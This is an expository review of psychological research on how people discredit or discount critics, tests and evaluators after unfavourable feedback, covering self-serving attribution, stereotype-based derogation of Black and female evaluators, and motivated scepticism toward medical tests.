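# Discrediting the source of an unfavourable evaluation, from human critics to AI assistants

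## What people can do with an unfavourable evaluation

People often respond to criticism by lowering their opinion of the critic. A learner driver who fails her test may decide that the examiner was biased against her, and an author may decide that the reviewer never read the paper. Social psychologists call this derogating the source and have studied it in experiments since the 1950s. Much of their disagreement is about why it happens. Some people discredit a critic to keep a good opinion of themselves, but some critics are poor judges, and a person may have sound reasons for thinking so.

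Many institutions ask people to rate whoever evaluates them. Universities ask students to rate their teachers, some scientific conferences ask authors to rate their reviewers, and companies that build AI assistants train them partly on users' ratings of their answers. A low rating may mean that the evaluator did a bad job or that the person disliked the verdict, and institutions can't tell which from the rating alone.

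A student whose marker calls her essay weak can accept the verdict and rewrite the essay. She can give the verdict little weight because markers differ and this one had sixty essays to mark. Or she can decide that the marker is incompetent, biased or careless. She can also combine these responses, for example by deciding that the marker is incompetent but still rewriting the conclusion.

The student is the recipient, the person whose work, conduct, ability or views the evaluation concerns. The marker is the source, which means whoever or whatever delivers an evaluation, including a test, a news outlet or an AI system. Derogation means lowering one's opinion of the source's competence, fairness or reliability after an unfavourable evaluation. Discounting means giving an evaluation less weight in one's own beliefs, whether or not one's opinion of the source falls. The student who blames the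 sixty essays discounts the evaluation without derogating the marker.

Mettee and colleagues (1971) pointed out in *The effect of being shunned upon the desire to affiliate* that open criticism makes it easy to derogate the critic. Someone whose ideas a critic dismisses aloud can conclude that the ideas were stupid or that the critic is a stupid judge of ideas, but someone whom others merely avoid has too little information to settle on either conclusion.

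"Discounting" has another meaning in psychology. In the early 1970s, Harold Kelley, who studied how people infer the causes of events, proposed a discounting principle, under which a person gives one possible cause less credit when another plausible cause is also present. If the marker has a known grudge against the student, the student has less reason to blame the essay for the low mark. In Kelley's sense, she is discounting the essay as a cause of the mark. She will probably discount the verdict as well, but she could also do that without a rival cause in mind, because one mark is weak evidence.

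Harding and Dietrich (1995), in *Self-protective attributions in stigmatized individuals*, gave 67 undergraduates feedback from an evaluator who was either prejudiced or unprejudiced. Some of the students belonged to groups about which others hold negative attitudes. Among students outside these stigmatised groups, self-esteem rose after feedback from the prejudiced evaluator and fell after feedback from the unprejudiced one. The stigmatised students' self-esteem did not change. Harding and Dietrich concluded that these students had attributed the feedback to prejudice and so had no need to restore their self-esteem. That is possible, but with about seventeen people in each condition, an unchanged score is weak evidence of what they were thinking.

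It is hard to say how often people reject criticism outright. Ulichney, Jarcho and Helion, in *The Self, Emotion, & Regulation Model of Giving and Receiving Constructive Feedback*, write that employees reject about one-third of negative feedback, citing a 1996 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi. But that meta-analysis measured performance, and found that feedback made it worse in about one-third of cases. Performance can improve or decline whether or not people accept the criticism.

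### Taking credit and placing blame

Blaming the marker is one form of what psychologists call self-serving attribution, the habit of crediting oneself for success and blaming outside causes for failure. The student could equally blame something other than the source of the evaluation, such as a bad night's sleep or an unfair question.

The habit is common and, on average, strong. *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) pooled 266 studies and found that people attributed good events more than bad ones to causes that were internal to themselves, lasting and general. The gap averaged 0.96 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology. It was about 1.05 in samples from the United States and 0.30 in Asian samples. Most of the events people were explaining involved no evaluator, so these figures do not measure how far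 someone's opinion of a critic will fall.

They also leave the cause of the habit open. In 1975 Dale Miller and Michael Ross reviewed the available experiments and argued that ordinary inference could produce much of the pattern. Daryl Bem had made a similar point in 1972. According to *Attributing the causes of group performance*, he argued that someone who expects to succeed at a task should sensibly attribute success to themselves and failure to unusual circumstances, while someone who expects to fail should do the reverse. Most people expect to succeed at most of what they try, so most people will look self-serving. Miller and Ross added that people see a closer link between effort and result when their results are improving than when they fail every time. They also found reasonable support for the claim that people take extra credit after success, but very little for the claim that people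 protect themselves after failure, which is the part that matters for derogation. Later reviews found the effect after failure in most but not all kinds of experiment.

Ross himself soon published contrary evidence. In *Facilitation of ego-biased attributions by means of self-serving observer feedback*, Sicoly and Ross (1977) told 70 women that they had succeeded or failed at a task said to measure social sensitivity, then asked how much responsibility they took for the result. The women's answers showed both self-enhancing and self-protective biases, which Sicoly and Ross judged hard to explain without a motive.

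Campbell and Sedikides (1999), in *Self-Threat Magnifies the Self-Serving Bias*, examined when the bias grows. Earlier experimenters had varied fourteen conditions, including the importance of the task, the person's self-esteem, and whether the person had chosen the task. Campbell and Sedikides proposed that threat to the self was the common factor, and their meta-analysis found a larger bias where the threat was greater. This favours a motivational explanation, since a purely inferential account gives no obvious reason why the importance of the task should matter. The evidence is less decisive for some of the other conditions. People with high self-esteem have more to lose from a failure, but they also have more reason to find it surprising, so Bem's argument also predicts a larger asymmetry for them.

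### Experiments on opinions of the evaluator

Besides asking recipients what caused a result, as in studies of attribution, researchers have asked them what they thought of the person who judged them. O. J. Harvey, Harold Kelley and Martin Shapiro published one of the first such experiments in 1957. They gave people unfavourable ratings of themselves, supposedly from a friend or a stranger, and varied how unfavourable the ratings were. They then looked at whether recipients changed their view of themselves, of the rater, or of what the rating meant. Recipients' opinions of the rater fell, but derogating the rater was only one of several ways of reducing discomfort that Harvey and his colleagues were studying.

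Other researchers doubted that criticism has one typical effect. By the mid-1970s two theories competed. According to self-enhancement theory, everyone wants praise, and in the theory's strong form people with a low opinion of themselves want it most. According to self-consistency theory, people want evaluations that match the opinion they already have of themselves, even a poor one, because a predictable social world is easier to live in. Experiments had supported both. In a 1975 review, Sidney Shrauger suggested that the results depended on what the experimenter measured. As Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987) summarise his proposal in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, judgements, such as whether the feedback was an apt description, fit self-consistency theory, while feelings, such as pleasure or disappointment, fit self-enhancement theory. They thought the proposal was weak because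 Shrauger had no study that measured both.

Swann and colleagues recruited undergraduates who had scored in the top or bottom fifth of a large group on a questionnaire about social confidence. Each participant read a dull passage aloud while an evaluator supposedly watched through a soundproof one-way mirror. A few minutes later, the experimenter gave them a handwritten note that described them as either socially confident or anxious and doubtful. The researchers had written both notes beforehand, so neither was based on the reading. The participants then rated the evaluator's competence and how much they liked the evaluator. In the study's averages below, higher numbers are better, and the competence scale runs from 4 to 36.

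| Participant's view of self | Verdict | Evaluator's competence | Liking for evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Favourable | 26.3 | 12.9 |
| Good | Unfavourable | 12.1 | 7.0 |
| Poor | Favourable | 18.2 | 12.9 |
| Poor | Unfavourable | 22.5 | 10.1 |

Confident participants gave a critic less than half the competence score they gave an admirer, but participants with a poor view of themselves thought the critic was the better judge. Both groups liked the critic less and felt more depressed, anxious and hostile after criticism, including those who thought it accurate. The "poor" group averaged 46 on a scale whose midpoint was 48, so these were people with middling opinions of themselves in a population of confident students. A later experiment, *Self-Consistency, self-enhancement, and accuracy in reactions to feedback*, gave 172 people good or bad results on an anagram test and found a broadly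 similar division. People's feelings depended on how favourable the results were, while their judgements of accuracy depended on how they already saw themselves.

### Three reasons for thinking less of a critic

The confident participants' reaction looks like wounded pride. It is open to two other readings as well.

On the self-protective reading, criticism threatens a self-image the recipient wants to keep, and finding fault with the critic removes the threat. Ulichney and colleagues describe this as a problem of managing emotion, in which the recipient has to reduce the bad feeling and may do so by rethinking what the criticism is for or by refusing to engage with it. Psychologists call the thinking involved motivated reasoning, which means bending an inference towards the conclusion one wants to be true. Without necessarily noticing, the student looks harder for the marker's mistakes than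 she would have after a good mark, and finds some.

People can also come to doubt a critic through reasonable inference, without any wish to protect themselves. A healthy person whose thermometer reads 45 degrees suspects the thermometer. A student with years of high marks has similar grounds for suspecting a marker who calls her work poor, although she should also lose a little confidence in the essay. Under Bayesian updating, which revises beliefs by the rules of probability, how much each opinion should change depends on how sure she was of each beforehand. Unlike self-protection, this account predicts that surprising praise should also lower the source's credibility. Swann and colleagues found this among people with a poor view of themselves, who thought the admiring evaluator less competent than the critical one. Their confident participants could have been reasoning in the same way.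 Two observers who watched the readings rated the confident participants as more sociable than the others, so the participants' opinions of themselves had some basis.

Such a reaction can still be biased. A person can reason correctly from an inflated opinion of their own work and end up distrusting every honest critic. The bias is then in the opinion they started with, and researchers will miss it if they examine only how the person handled the latest evaluation.

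The remaining possibility is dislike. A person hurt by criticism may rate the critic lower out of resentment, or to get even, without changing their mind about the critic's judgement. Retaliation makes most sense where the rating has consequences, as when a department uses student ratings to decide promotions. Dislike should also lower ratings of qualities that the verdict gave no information about, such as the marker's punctuality. But it does not automatically lower every other judgement. Swann's less confident participants liked the critic less but rated the critic's competence higher.

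### What a study needs in order to tell them apart

Any of these explanations could account for a person's low opinion of a critic after an unfavourable evaluation, or the critic may simply have been bad. Four features of a study reduce the number of possible explanations.

The most basic way to study how people respond to an unfavourable evaluation is to assign verdicts at random. In ordinary life, people who get bad verdicts differ from people who get good ones, and harsh evaluators may differ from lenient ones in care or skill. If verdicts are random and the source is otherwise identical, any difference in how people rate the source comes from the verdict. Randomisation does not show how the verdict changed the ratings, however, because an invented criticism both wounds a confident person's pride and contradicts what that person had reason to believe.

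Researchers can also use detached observers, participants who see someone else's evaluation and rate its source without their own self-image at stake. Jones, Hester and colleagues (1959), in *Reactions to Unfavorable Personal Evaluations*, used an early version in which one member of a pair listened to belittling criticism while the other looked on. If the person criticised thinks worse of the critic than the onlooker does, the difference suggests that being the target affected the judgement. The comparison works only if both know the same things. Our student remembers years of good marks that a stranger reading the marker's comment doesn't know about, so the stranger may have good reason to trust the marker more. To correct for this, experimenters can give the observer the student's record, or ask the student how good she thinks the essay is before she gets the verdict. Observers may also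 dislike a harsh critic on someone else's behalf.

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely assign verdicts at random, so it helps to have a measure of the source's quality that does not depend on the recipient. For a marker, this could be how closely her marks match those other experienced markers give the same essays. If two markers are equally good by that measure and students rate the stricter one lower, the gap is outcome-induced bias, which is the part of a rating of a source that is due to the verdict the rater received from it and has no basis in its quality. The measure must be a good one, because a stricter marker may also be more careful, and a crude measure will miss that. The term covers any mix of wounded pride, honest misjudgement and spite, and the mix may not matter to someone who only wants to correct the ratings.

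Finally, a study should ask about competence and liking separately, because a single overall score merges the two. In Swann's data, competence ratings went together with judgements of how accurate the feedback was, mood scores formed a separate group, and only liking was tied to both. When Swann and colleagues asked about feelings first, participants rated the favourable evaluator 5.6 points higher than the critic on liking. When the questions on accuracy and competence came first, the gap was 2.2 points. The order did not affect competence ratings. Either the feelings had faded in the few minutes it took to fill in the form, or judging the critic had weakened them.

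## Recipients of praise or criticism from Black and female evaluators

Ziva Kunda, a social psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, argued in 1990 that motivated reasoning has limits, because people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it in a way that seems reasonable. People who want to think badly of a critic therefore need a reason, and when the critic is Black or a woman, a stereotype can provide one. Someone who would never say that Black managers are incompetent may still find the idea coming to mind after a Black manager criticises her.

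Someone with a fixed prejudice would rate a Black evaluator lower whether he gave praise or criticism. If people instead use a negative stereotype to protect themselves, they should rate him lower after criticism but not after praise, since someone who has just been praised would like to think the praise came from a good judge.

### Black managers and doctors

Lisa Sinclair's doctoral thesis at Waterloo, *Justifying desired impressions of evaluators* (1998), reports three studies. In the first, a Black or White manager praised or criticised each participant, who then judged the manager's competence. Participants who had heard criticism rated the Black manager as less competent than the White one, but those who had heard praise did not, and neither did detached observers.

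Sinclair took the observers' results as evidence of self-protection. If criticizing someone simply made a Black manager look less competent to people with the stereotype in mind, observers should have rated him lower too.

A rival explanation requires only prejudiced starting beliefs, with no self-protection. Suppose a participant believes that nine in ten White managers are good judges of people, but only eight in ten Black managers. She is sure of her own abilities, and she expects a good judge to criticise someone like her one time in ten and a poor judge one time in two. By the rules of probability, criticism should lower her confidence that the White manager is a good judge from 90 per cent to about 64, and her confidence in the Black manager from 80 per cent to about 44. The gap grows from 10 points to 20, although she has reasoned correctly from her starting beliefs. After praise,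 the figures would be about 94 and 88, a gap of 6 points. An observer with the same starting beliefs who knows nothing about her abilities would learn little about the managers from either verdict, so the gap would stay near 10 points.

On this account, the gap should be smaller after praise and among observers, but not disappear. Sinclair reported no gap in either case, which favours self-protection. But distinguishing a small gap from none requires a large sample, and few laboratory experiments of the 1990s had one, so the competence ratings alone don't show which explanation is right.

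In the second study, Sinclair measured which stereotypes came to participants' minds. A Black doctor belongs to two groups with very different stereotypes, and people can think of him mainly as Black or mainly as a doctor. Psychologists call a stereotype active when it comes to mind, even if the person doesn't use it in a judgement. The researchers gave participants word fragments that could be completed in more than one way. In an invented example, HOS followed by five blanks can become "hospital" or "hostages", and someone who is thinking about doctors is more likely to write "hospital".

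Participants whom the Black doctor had criticised activated the stereotype of Black people and inhibited the stereotype of doctors, meaning that they kept it out of mind. Participants whom he had praised did the opposite. The probability example above can't easily explain this, because someone who starts with a low opinion of Black professionals and reasons correctly has no reason to think less about race after being praised.

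The third study compared participants high and low in prejudice, all of whom had heard praise from a Black doctor. Only the highly prejudiced participants inhibited the stereotype of Black people. Sinclair argued that people can inhibit a stereotype only if it would otherwise have come to mind, and that it would not have done so for the less prejudiced participants. Both groups activated the doctor stereotype, since both had reason to want a distinguished admirer. Sinclair and Kunda (1999) drew the same conclusions in *Reactions to a Black Professional*, the published account of this research, and again reported that detached observers showed none of the effects.

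Word fragments are useful for studying race because participants who know they are being asked about prejudice may hide it, and few would guess what a word puzzle is for. Daniel Gilbert and Gregory Hixon used the method in 1991 to study when stereotypes of Asian people come to mind. But each person completes only a few relevant fragments, so individual scores are noisy, and common words turn up more often whatever the person is thinking about. The scores also show only what comes to mind, which the participant may reject. Inhibition is harder to establish because researchers infer it when one group writes fewer stereotypical words than another, and the same difference would appear if the stereotype had never become active in the first group. Sinclair's finding that prejudice made a difference helps the case for inhibition, but it rests on a comparison of subgroups, which are smaller than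 the full sample.

No independent team seems to have repeated these studies with Black evaluators. The competence ratings are the more direct evidence, but they come from Canadian participants in the 1990s, so the size of the gap elsewhere or today is unknown.

### Female managers and professors

Sinclair and Kunda applied the same reasoning to women in 2000, in a paper subtitled *She's Fine If She Praised Me but Incompetent If She Criticized Me*. They proposed that people criticized by a woman can draw on the stereotype that women are less competent than men. They studied managers and also professors from real courses that students had taken.

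In one study, students rated their courses shortly after the term's grades came out. Students with good grades rated male and female professors about the same. Students with bad grades rated both lower, as many other researchers have found, but they rated the women lower than the men. The two groups' courses overlapped, and male and female professors gave similar grades on average, so neither difficult subjects nor strict marking by women explains the result. The sample was modest, at about 190 students. That figure comes from Hoorens, Dekkers and Deschrijver (2020), who adapted the study in *Gender Bias in Student Evaluations of Teaching* with 568 participants and put the original sample at roughly a third of that.

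Hoorens and colleagues argue that a gender gap found only among students with poor grades would be unequivocal evidence of bias, because a real difference in teaching quality would show up among all students. This is a little too strong, because a teacher can be good for able students and bad for those who struggle, and grades weren't assigned at random. It would be odd, though, if this pattern were common among female teachers and rare among male ones.

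A much larger study, *Gender Bias in Teaching Evaluations* by Mengel, Sauermann and Zölitz, shows that the gap does not depend on a bad grade. It covers 19,952 evaluations from a university that assigned students to instructors at random. Female instructors received lower ratings, although an instructor's gender affected neither students' grades nor the hours they spent studying. Some of the disadvantage female teachers face is therefore probably a general bias, and any motivated use of the stereotype would add to it.

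Researchers can study how much a grade affects students' opinions of an instructor by surveying the same students before and after they receive it. In *Evaluation of Women in Economics* (2022), Whitney Buser, Cassondra Batz-Barbarich and Jill Hayter surveyed students in introductory economics courses early in the term, before the instructors had judged anyone, and again after the first exam grades came back. Ratings of female instructors fell relative to those of male instructors between the two surveys. However, the students had also had several more weeks of teaching by the second survey, so the grade was not the only thing that had changed.

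Buser and her colleagues explained the change differently from Sinclair and Kunda. In their account, people expect women to be warm, and they penalise a woman who hands out grades and corrections because she breaks that expectation. This explanation does not require recipients to be protecting their self-esteem. The two explanations therefore make different predictions. If broken expectations are the cause, observers should also disapprove of the woman, even though they have no pride of their own to protect, and a woman who criticises kindly should escape most of the penalty.

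*Motivated Stereotyping of Women*, a doctoral dissertation from Bowling Green State University, asked 176 undergraduates to imagine themselves as clients of a male or female psychotherapist. They received typed feedback with a photograph of the therapist, and the feedback was positive, bluntly negative, or negative but kind. Two of the five hypotheses received partial support, and the other three received none. One possible reason is that people expect therapists to be women, which would make the stereotype of female incompetence less useful for discrediting a female therapist. Another is that each of the six conditions had only about 29 students, who were reading about an imaginary session. The results do not confirm Sinclair and Kunda's account, but they are only weak evidence against it.

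### Imagined grades and self-affirmation

Hoorens and colleagues tried to replicate the finding about professors and to remove the bias. They used an imaginary professor, partly to avoid the legal and ethical problems of interfering with real ratings. The participants were first-year students in Belgium, 470 women and 96 men. Each read about a course in academic skills taught by a Professor Demuynck, who was "he" in half the copies and "she" in the other half. The students imagined that they had finished the paper on time and given a talk that went well. They then read that the professor had given them either 14 out of 20, a distinction, or 6, a clear fail, and had commented that the work showed great or little commitment.

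The students rated the professor and the course from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. Among students who did nothing beforehand, the average was 6.87 after the good grade and 5.32 after the bad one. The bad grade lowered the male professor's average by about 1.1 points and the female professor's by about 2.1. Students who got the bad grade rated the man about three-quarters of a point higher than the woman, a moderately large difference of 0.63 standard deviations. Students who got the good grade rated the woman very slightly higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

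This experiment is a good replication of the pattern in the real course ratings, with random assignment and in another country. It is weaker evidence about the motive, because no detached observers took part and the story itself gave readers grounds for doubting the professor. A student who has met the deadline and given a good talk, and then hears that she showed little commitment, has reason to think the professor is mistaken. That would explain why the ratings fell, but not why they fell further for a female professor, unless the students began with less confidence in her.

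The students also rated the professor on specific traits, some about competence ("expert", "lazy") and some about warmth ("friendly", "condescending"). The bad grade lowered these ratings too, but the professor's gender made no reliable difference. Hoorens and colleagues had expected this, since a vague question leaves more room for bias than a precise one. But Sinclair and Kunda's explanation concerns competence in particular, and Hoorens's team had averaged competence with warmth and opinions of the course, which could have hidden a gap in competence alone. The students also gave slightly lower marks to the evaluation form itself after an imagined fail, 4.96 against 5.11 on a seven-point scale. A general bad mood would lower ratings even of a form that had not judged anybody, and it may also account for part of the drop in the professor's ratings.

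The other students began with a self-affirmation exercise, in which they reflected on something that supports a good opinion of oneself. One group ranked fifteen values, such as health, friendship or religion, and wrote about why the top one mattered to them. Another group compared themselves with their peers on 26 traits, chosen because most people think they are better than average on them. In theory, people who feel secure about themselves in general have less need to defend themselves on any one point. Earlier researchers had found that such exercises make people less defensive about criticism. In 1997, Steven Fein and Steven Spencer had also found that they reduce the prejudice people show after a blow to their self-esteem, even when its target had nothing to do with the blow.

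The exercises closed the gender gap after a bad grade, as Hoorens and colleagues had expected, but they unexpectedly did so by lowering ratings of the man. After either exercise, ratings of the male professor who had failed the student fell by about half a standard deviation, while ratings of the female professor did not change reliably. The researchers concluded that the original gap came from leniency towards the man. In their account, students mark down a professor who fails them but go easier on a man because he matches their picture of a professor, and affirmation removed that leniency. Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele similarly found in 2000 that affirmation reduced partisan bias by making people harsher on someone who shared their views.

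The overall pattern is more secure than the details. Each of the twelve conditions had between 46 and 49 students, and the two comparisons in which the man's ratings fell only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The woman's ratings may also have changed by an amount too small for the study to detect. Because Professor Demuynck is fictional, his ratings can't be compared with his true quality to decide whether the students had been too generous to him or had become too harsh.

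The result also fits poorly with the self-protection explanation. If students mark down a professor to protect themselves, those who already feel secure should do it less, and their ratings after a bad grade should rise towards those after a good one. But the gap between the two ratings didn't shrink. It was 1.55 points among students who had done no exercise and 1.78 in the sample as a whole. Perhaps an imagined fail is too mild to call for much self-protection. Or perhaps students who have just rated themselves smarter and more dedicated than their peers see a 6 out of 20 as less deserved, which gives them a better reason to doubt the professor.

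Hoorens and colleagues were cautious about recommending affirmation to universities. After the exercises, students who thought well of the male professor also tended to think well of the evaluation form (a correlation of 0.36), but there was almost no correlation for the female professor (0.03). If students who like a form are more willing to fill it in, voluntary evaluations would capture more of the favourable opinions of male professors than of female professors, and the bias would return. This is only a possibility, because the researchers had not planned the analysis and did not measure whether students would submit a form. They preferred asking for ratings before students learn their grades, or in two parts, one before the exam and one after. They also suggested that universities could check whether their own gender gap is larger among students with poor grades.

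Warning students about bias is a more direct remedy. In a field experiment published in 2019, David Peterson and colleagues raised the ratings of female instructors by adding an explanation of unconscious bias to the rating form, with a request to resist it. Hoorens and colleagues worried that such warnings may make students overcorrect, or annoy them into doing the reverse. Still, a warning that helps women seems easier to defend to university staff than an exercise that works by making students think less of men.

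### When the recipient suspects prejudice

In all these studies, the recipient's own stereotypes counted against the critic. In other cases, a recipient from a group that others look down on can suspect the critic of prejudice. Calling the critic prejudiced discredits them as unfair and protects the recipient's self-esteem, but the accusation may also be true.

Jennifer Crocker, Kristin Voelkl, Maria Testa and Brenda Major published two experiments in 1991 as *Social Stigma*. In the first, 59 women received feedback from a male evaluator who either was or was not prejudiced against women. Those who got a bad evaluation from the prejudiced man attributed it to his prejudice and felt less depressed than women who got the same evaluation from the unprejudiced man. A similar later study by Harding and Dietrich found no change in stigmatised students' self-esteem.

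The women's conclusion was reasonable, because the researchers had led them to believe that the man was prejudiced, and a sensible person would give his opinion of a woman less weight. Their relief shows that the explanation was useful to them, but not that they reached it because it was useful. A detached observer with the same information would probably have reached it too.

In the second experiment, 38 Black and 45 White students received feedback from a White student who either could or could not see them. This let the Black students judge whether prejudice was possible, because an evaluator who doesn't know a person's race can hardly hold it against them. The Black students were more likely than the White students to blame prejudice when the evaluator could see them, as people weighing the evidence would be. They were also more likely to blame it for criticism than for praise, which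 fits self-protection but fits equally well with a belief that prejudiced people usually criticise. Criticism did less harm to their self-esteem when the evaluator could see them.

Praise from an evaluator who could see them, however, lowered the Black students' self-esteem. They had reason to suspect that a White student might be flattering them to avoid looking prejudiced, which would make the praise worth little. Students who were only protecting their self-esteem would have accepted the compliment. Each condition had only about ten Black students, so the size of the effects is uncertain. But the drop in self-esteem after praise is hard to explain unless these students doubted the evaluator for reasons beyond how the evaluation made them feel.

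A recipient's feelings are poor evidence of whether an evaluator is prejudiced. A student who says that her marker is biased against women may be protecting her self-esteem and also be right. To find out, someone could compare the marks the marker gives to named and anonymous essays.

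## People who fault the test that gave them a bad result

A test is a simpler source to study than a manager or a professor, because it has no race or sex to stereotype and nobody can retaliate by giving it a low rating. If people still think less of a test after a bad result, dislike and retaliation can explain little of their reaction. They are either protecting themselves or have some reason to doubt the result.

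### Tests of ability

In 1983, Robert Wyer and Dieter Frey gave people an intelligence test and told some they had done well and others they had done badly. Everyone then read a report with arguments for and against intelligence tests. Those told they had done badly judged the tests to be less valid, meaning worse at measuring intelligence, than did those told they had done well.

The people who had failed also remembered more of the arguments in favour of the tests. Refuting an argument takes attention, which helps memory. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, treated the extra recall as indirect evidence that these people had been trying to refute the arguments, but noted that there was no direct evidence of this. They may also have remembered the arguments because they found them surprising.

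In Pyszczynski, Greenberg and Holt (1985), participants learned that they had succeeded or failed on a test of social sensitivity, then read two studies, one concluding that the test was highly valid and the other that it was not. Those who had succeeded found the favourable study more convincing and better conducted than those who had failed did, and the unfavourable study less so. A bad mood after failure can't explain this, because it would have lowered ratings of both studies. But the comparison doesn't show which group was biased. People who failed may have been too hard on the favourable study, or people who succeeded too easy on it. A third group that had received no result would help to show which.

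Kunda noted that reasonable inference could also explain the results of both experiments, because people with good reason to think they are capable should doubt a test they do badly on.

*Compensatory Self-Inflation*, another experiment from 1985, is relevant to whether judging a test makes failure easier to bear. Participants succeeded or failed on a test, with some failures public and others private. The researchers asked half the participants to evaluate the test's good and bad points, then measured how favourably everyone saw themselves. Those who had evaluated the test saw themselves equally favourably whether they had succeeded or failed. The others saw themselves more favourably after a public failure, as if to make up for it, and less favourably after a private one. Judging the test may have given people a way to explain the failure, so they had less need for another defence. But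 they had to consider the test's good points too, and perhaps any task that took their minds off the result would have worked as well.

### The saliva strip

In two studies published in 1986 and 1988, Peter Ditto and several colleagues gave participants a laboratory test for a fictitious enzyme deficiency that supposedly carried health risks. Because the enzyme didn't exist, participants had no prior opinion about their result, as most people would with an intelligence test. Those who were told they had the deficiency rated the test as less accurate, and the deficiency as less serious, than those who were told they did not. Rating the test as less accurate is derogation of the test, while rating the deficiency as less serious makes the news easier to take without criticizing the test.

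Ditto and David Lopez (1992), in *Motivated Skepticism*, also measured what people did. Participants put saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. The researchers told some of them that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the same result was good news for the first group and bad news for the second.

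The people who got bad news took longer to decide that the test was finished, were more likely to test themselves again, and rated the test as less accurate. They also listed more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result. Listing irregularities is discounting rather than derogation, since even an excellent test can go wrong once.

Waiting times and repeat tests are useful evidence because few participants would think of them as expressing an opinion. Repeating a test can be sensible, since it takes a few seconds and may spare someone worry. But the researchers had described the deficiency as dangerous, so a false all-clear would have been worse than a false alarm. Someone who was simply being careful should have been at least as keen to repeat a good result.

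### Unequal scrutiny

Ditto and Lopez proposed that people examine unwelcome information more closely than welcome information. Someone who gets a good test result accepts it quickly, without asking how the test works. Someone who gets a bad result keeps looking for ways it could be wrong and will probably find some, since hardly any test is perfect. Each person may assess what she finds fairly, but the bad result gets more scrutiny. According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask whether they can believe a welcome claim, but whether they must believe an unwelcome one.

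Another experiment in *Motivated Skepticism* shows the same thing when the participants' own health or ability was not in question. They judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards one at a time, and the information on the cards was unflattering. According to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted by Decision Science News, a website about research on decisions, people who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something that would let them think well of him, while people who disliked him turned over a few and stopped.

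Deciding when to stop looking for evidence matters more outside the laboratory, where people have to gather it themselves. An essay on Read the Sequences, a website about reasoning, gives the example of buying a house. The buyer has no fixed set of houses to compare, so she has to decide when she has seen enough.

A person who checks only bad news can mislead herself even if she reads every result correctly. Suppose a test for a deficiency is wrong one time in ten, and its errors are independent. A woman accepts a good result, but repeats the test after a bad one and believes the second result if it is good. If she is healthy, her chance of ending up with a false alarm falls from 10 per cent to 1. If she has the deficiency, her chance of being wrongly reassured rises from 10 per cent to 19. Repeating a test is responsible, and she would probably say, sincerely, that she had been more careful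 than most people, but she was wrong to repeat it only when the result was bad.

This also helps to explain why people don't notice their own bias. Kunda argued that people reach the conclusions they want by searching their memories selectively for beliefs and rules that support them, without realising that they would have found different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. In one experiment she reviewed, participants judged how likely it was that a car in a hit-and-run accident was green, as a witness claimed. The answer depended on how reliable the witness was and how common green cars were, but people usually ignore how common the cars are. Participants asked to answer as the green car company's lawyer did take it into account. Kunda cautioned that they may simply have thought harder about the problem and found a rule that happened to help their client.

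### Varying the quality of the evidence

If people look harder at bad news than at good news, they should also be better at noticing whether the evidence for it is strong. Ditto and colleagues (1998) tested this prediction with another fictitious enzyme, called TAA. They told all participants that they had tested positive for it, but told half that TAA was good for their health and half that it was bad. They also varied the test's false-positive rate, which is how often it reports the enzyme in people who don't have it. Some participants heard that the rate was 10 per cent, and others that it was 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000.

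In *Motivated Thinking*, a review of research on how wishes affect reasoning, Molden and Higgins report that people who thought TAA was good for them judged the test highly valid regardless of how reliable they had heard it was. People who thought TAA was bad for them largely dismissed the less reliable test, and judged the result somewhat more valid when the test was highly reliable.

The people with bad news therefore paid attention to the error rate, while the others treated the two tests as equally good, although one produced false positives 200 times as often as the other. On this point those with bad news were the better judges, so the finding does not imply that everyone should react as people do to good news. Those with bad news also did not simply reject whatever they disliked, since they trusted the more reliable test more than the unreliable one. They trusted it only somewhat more,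 however, so strong evidence did not remove their doubts.

An older experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) suggests that people may also need criticisms of evidence before they reject it. They gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one concluding that it deterred crime and one that it did not. People were more critical of the methods of the study that contradicted their views, complaining for example that the sample was too small. But the researchers had given them a list of criticisms. After reading a single study, and before seeing any criticisms, participants on both sides had moved towards its conclusion. Kunda took this to mean that people believe unwelcome evidence when they cannot refute it. If so, a testing company that publishes its test's weaknesses should expect people with bad results to use them most.

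Scrutiny also takes effort. Ditto and colleagues found that people with bad news spent longer examining the evidence and thought of more reasons why it might be unreliable. When the researchers kept people's minds busy with something else, known as putting them under cognitive load, they were much less critical of unfavourable evidence. This is good evidence that the doubts come from extra thinking, because distraction should have made little difference if people disbelieved bad news as soon as they heard it.

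Urging people to think carefully about a bad result may not make them fairer. Kunda suspected that people who badly want to be right, but also want a particular answer, may put the extra effort into justifying that answer. In 1990, she said nobody had seriously tested this.

### Surprising results

As with human critics, a strong reply to all of this is that an unexpected result deserves more checking whether or not it is welcome. A cashier who finds the till £500 over ought to count again, just as she would if it were £500 short. Bad news about health is usually unexpected too. Kunda noted that college students tend to assume they are and will remain healthier than average. They would have had reason to doubt a test strip that indicated otherwise, even if they had no strong feelings about the matter.

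Edwards and Smith (1996) set out to explain why people scrutinise arguments that conflict with their beliefs but accept compatible ones at face value. Their explanation relies on belief alone, so it doesn't require anyone to want a particular conclusion.

Some people outside the laboratory also reason this way. In interviews about a Covid test that involved gargling, published as *From disgusting and complicated to simple and brilliant*, a 63-year-old woman explained that if she felt fine, the test result was right. *Post-test adverse psychological effects and coping mechanisms amongst HIV self-tested individuals* reports interviews with couples in Blantyre, Malawi, who had tested themselves for HIV with a swab of oral fluid. Some doubted the test because they knew that HIV is found in blood. Where only one partner tested positive, both partners sometimes doubted the negative result. Wishful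 thinking doesn't easily explain why an uninfected person would doubt his own negative result, but he might well expect to have caught the virus from his partner. Interviews can't show how common such doubts are, or separate them from the distress that many of the couples felt.

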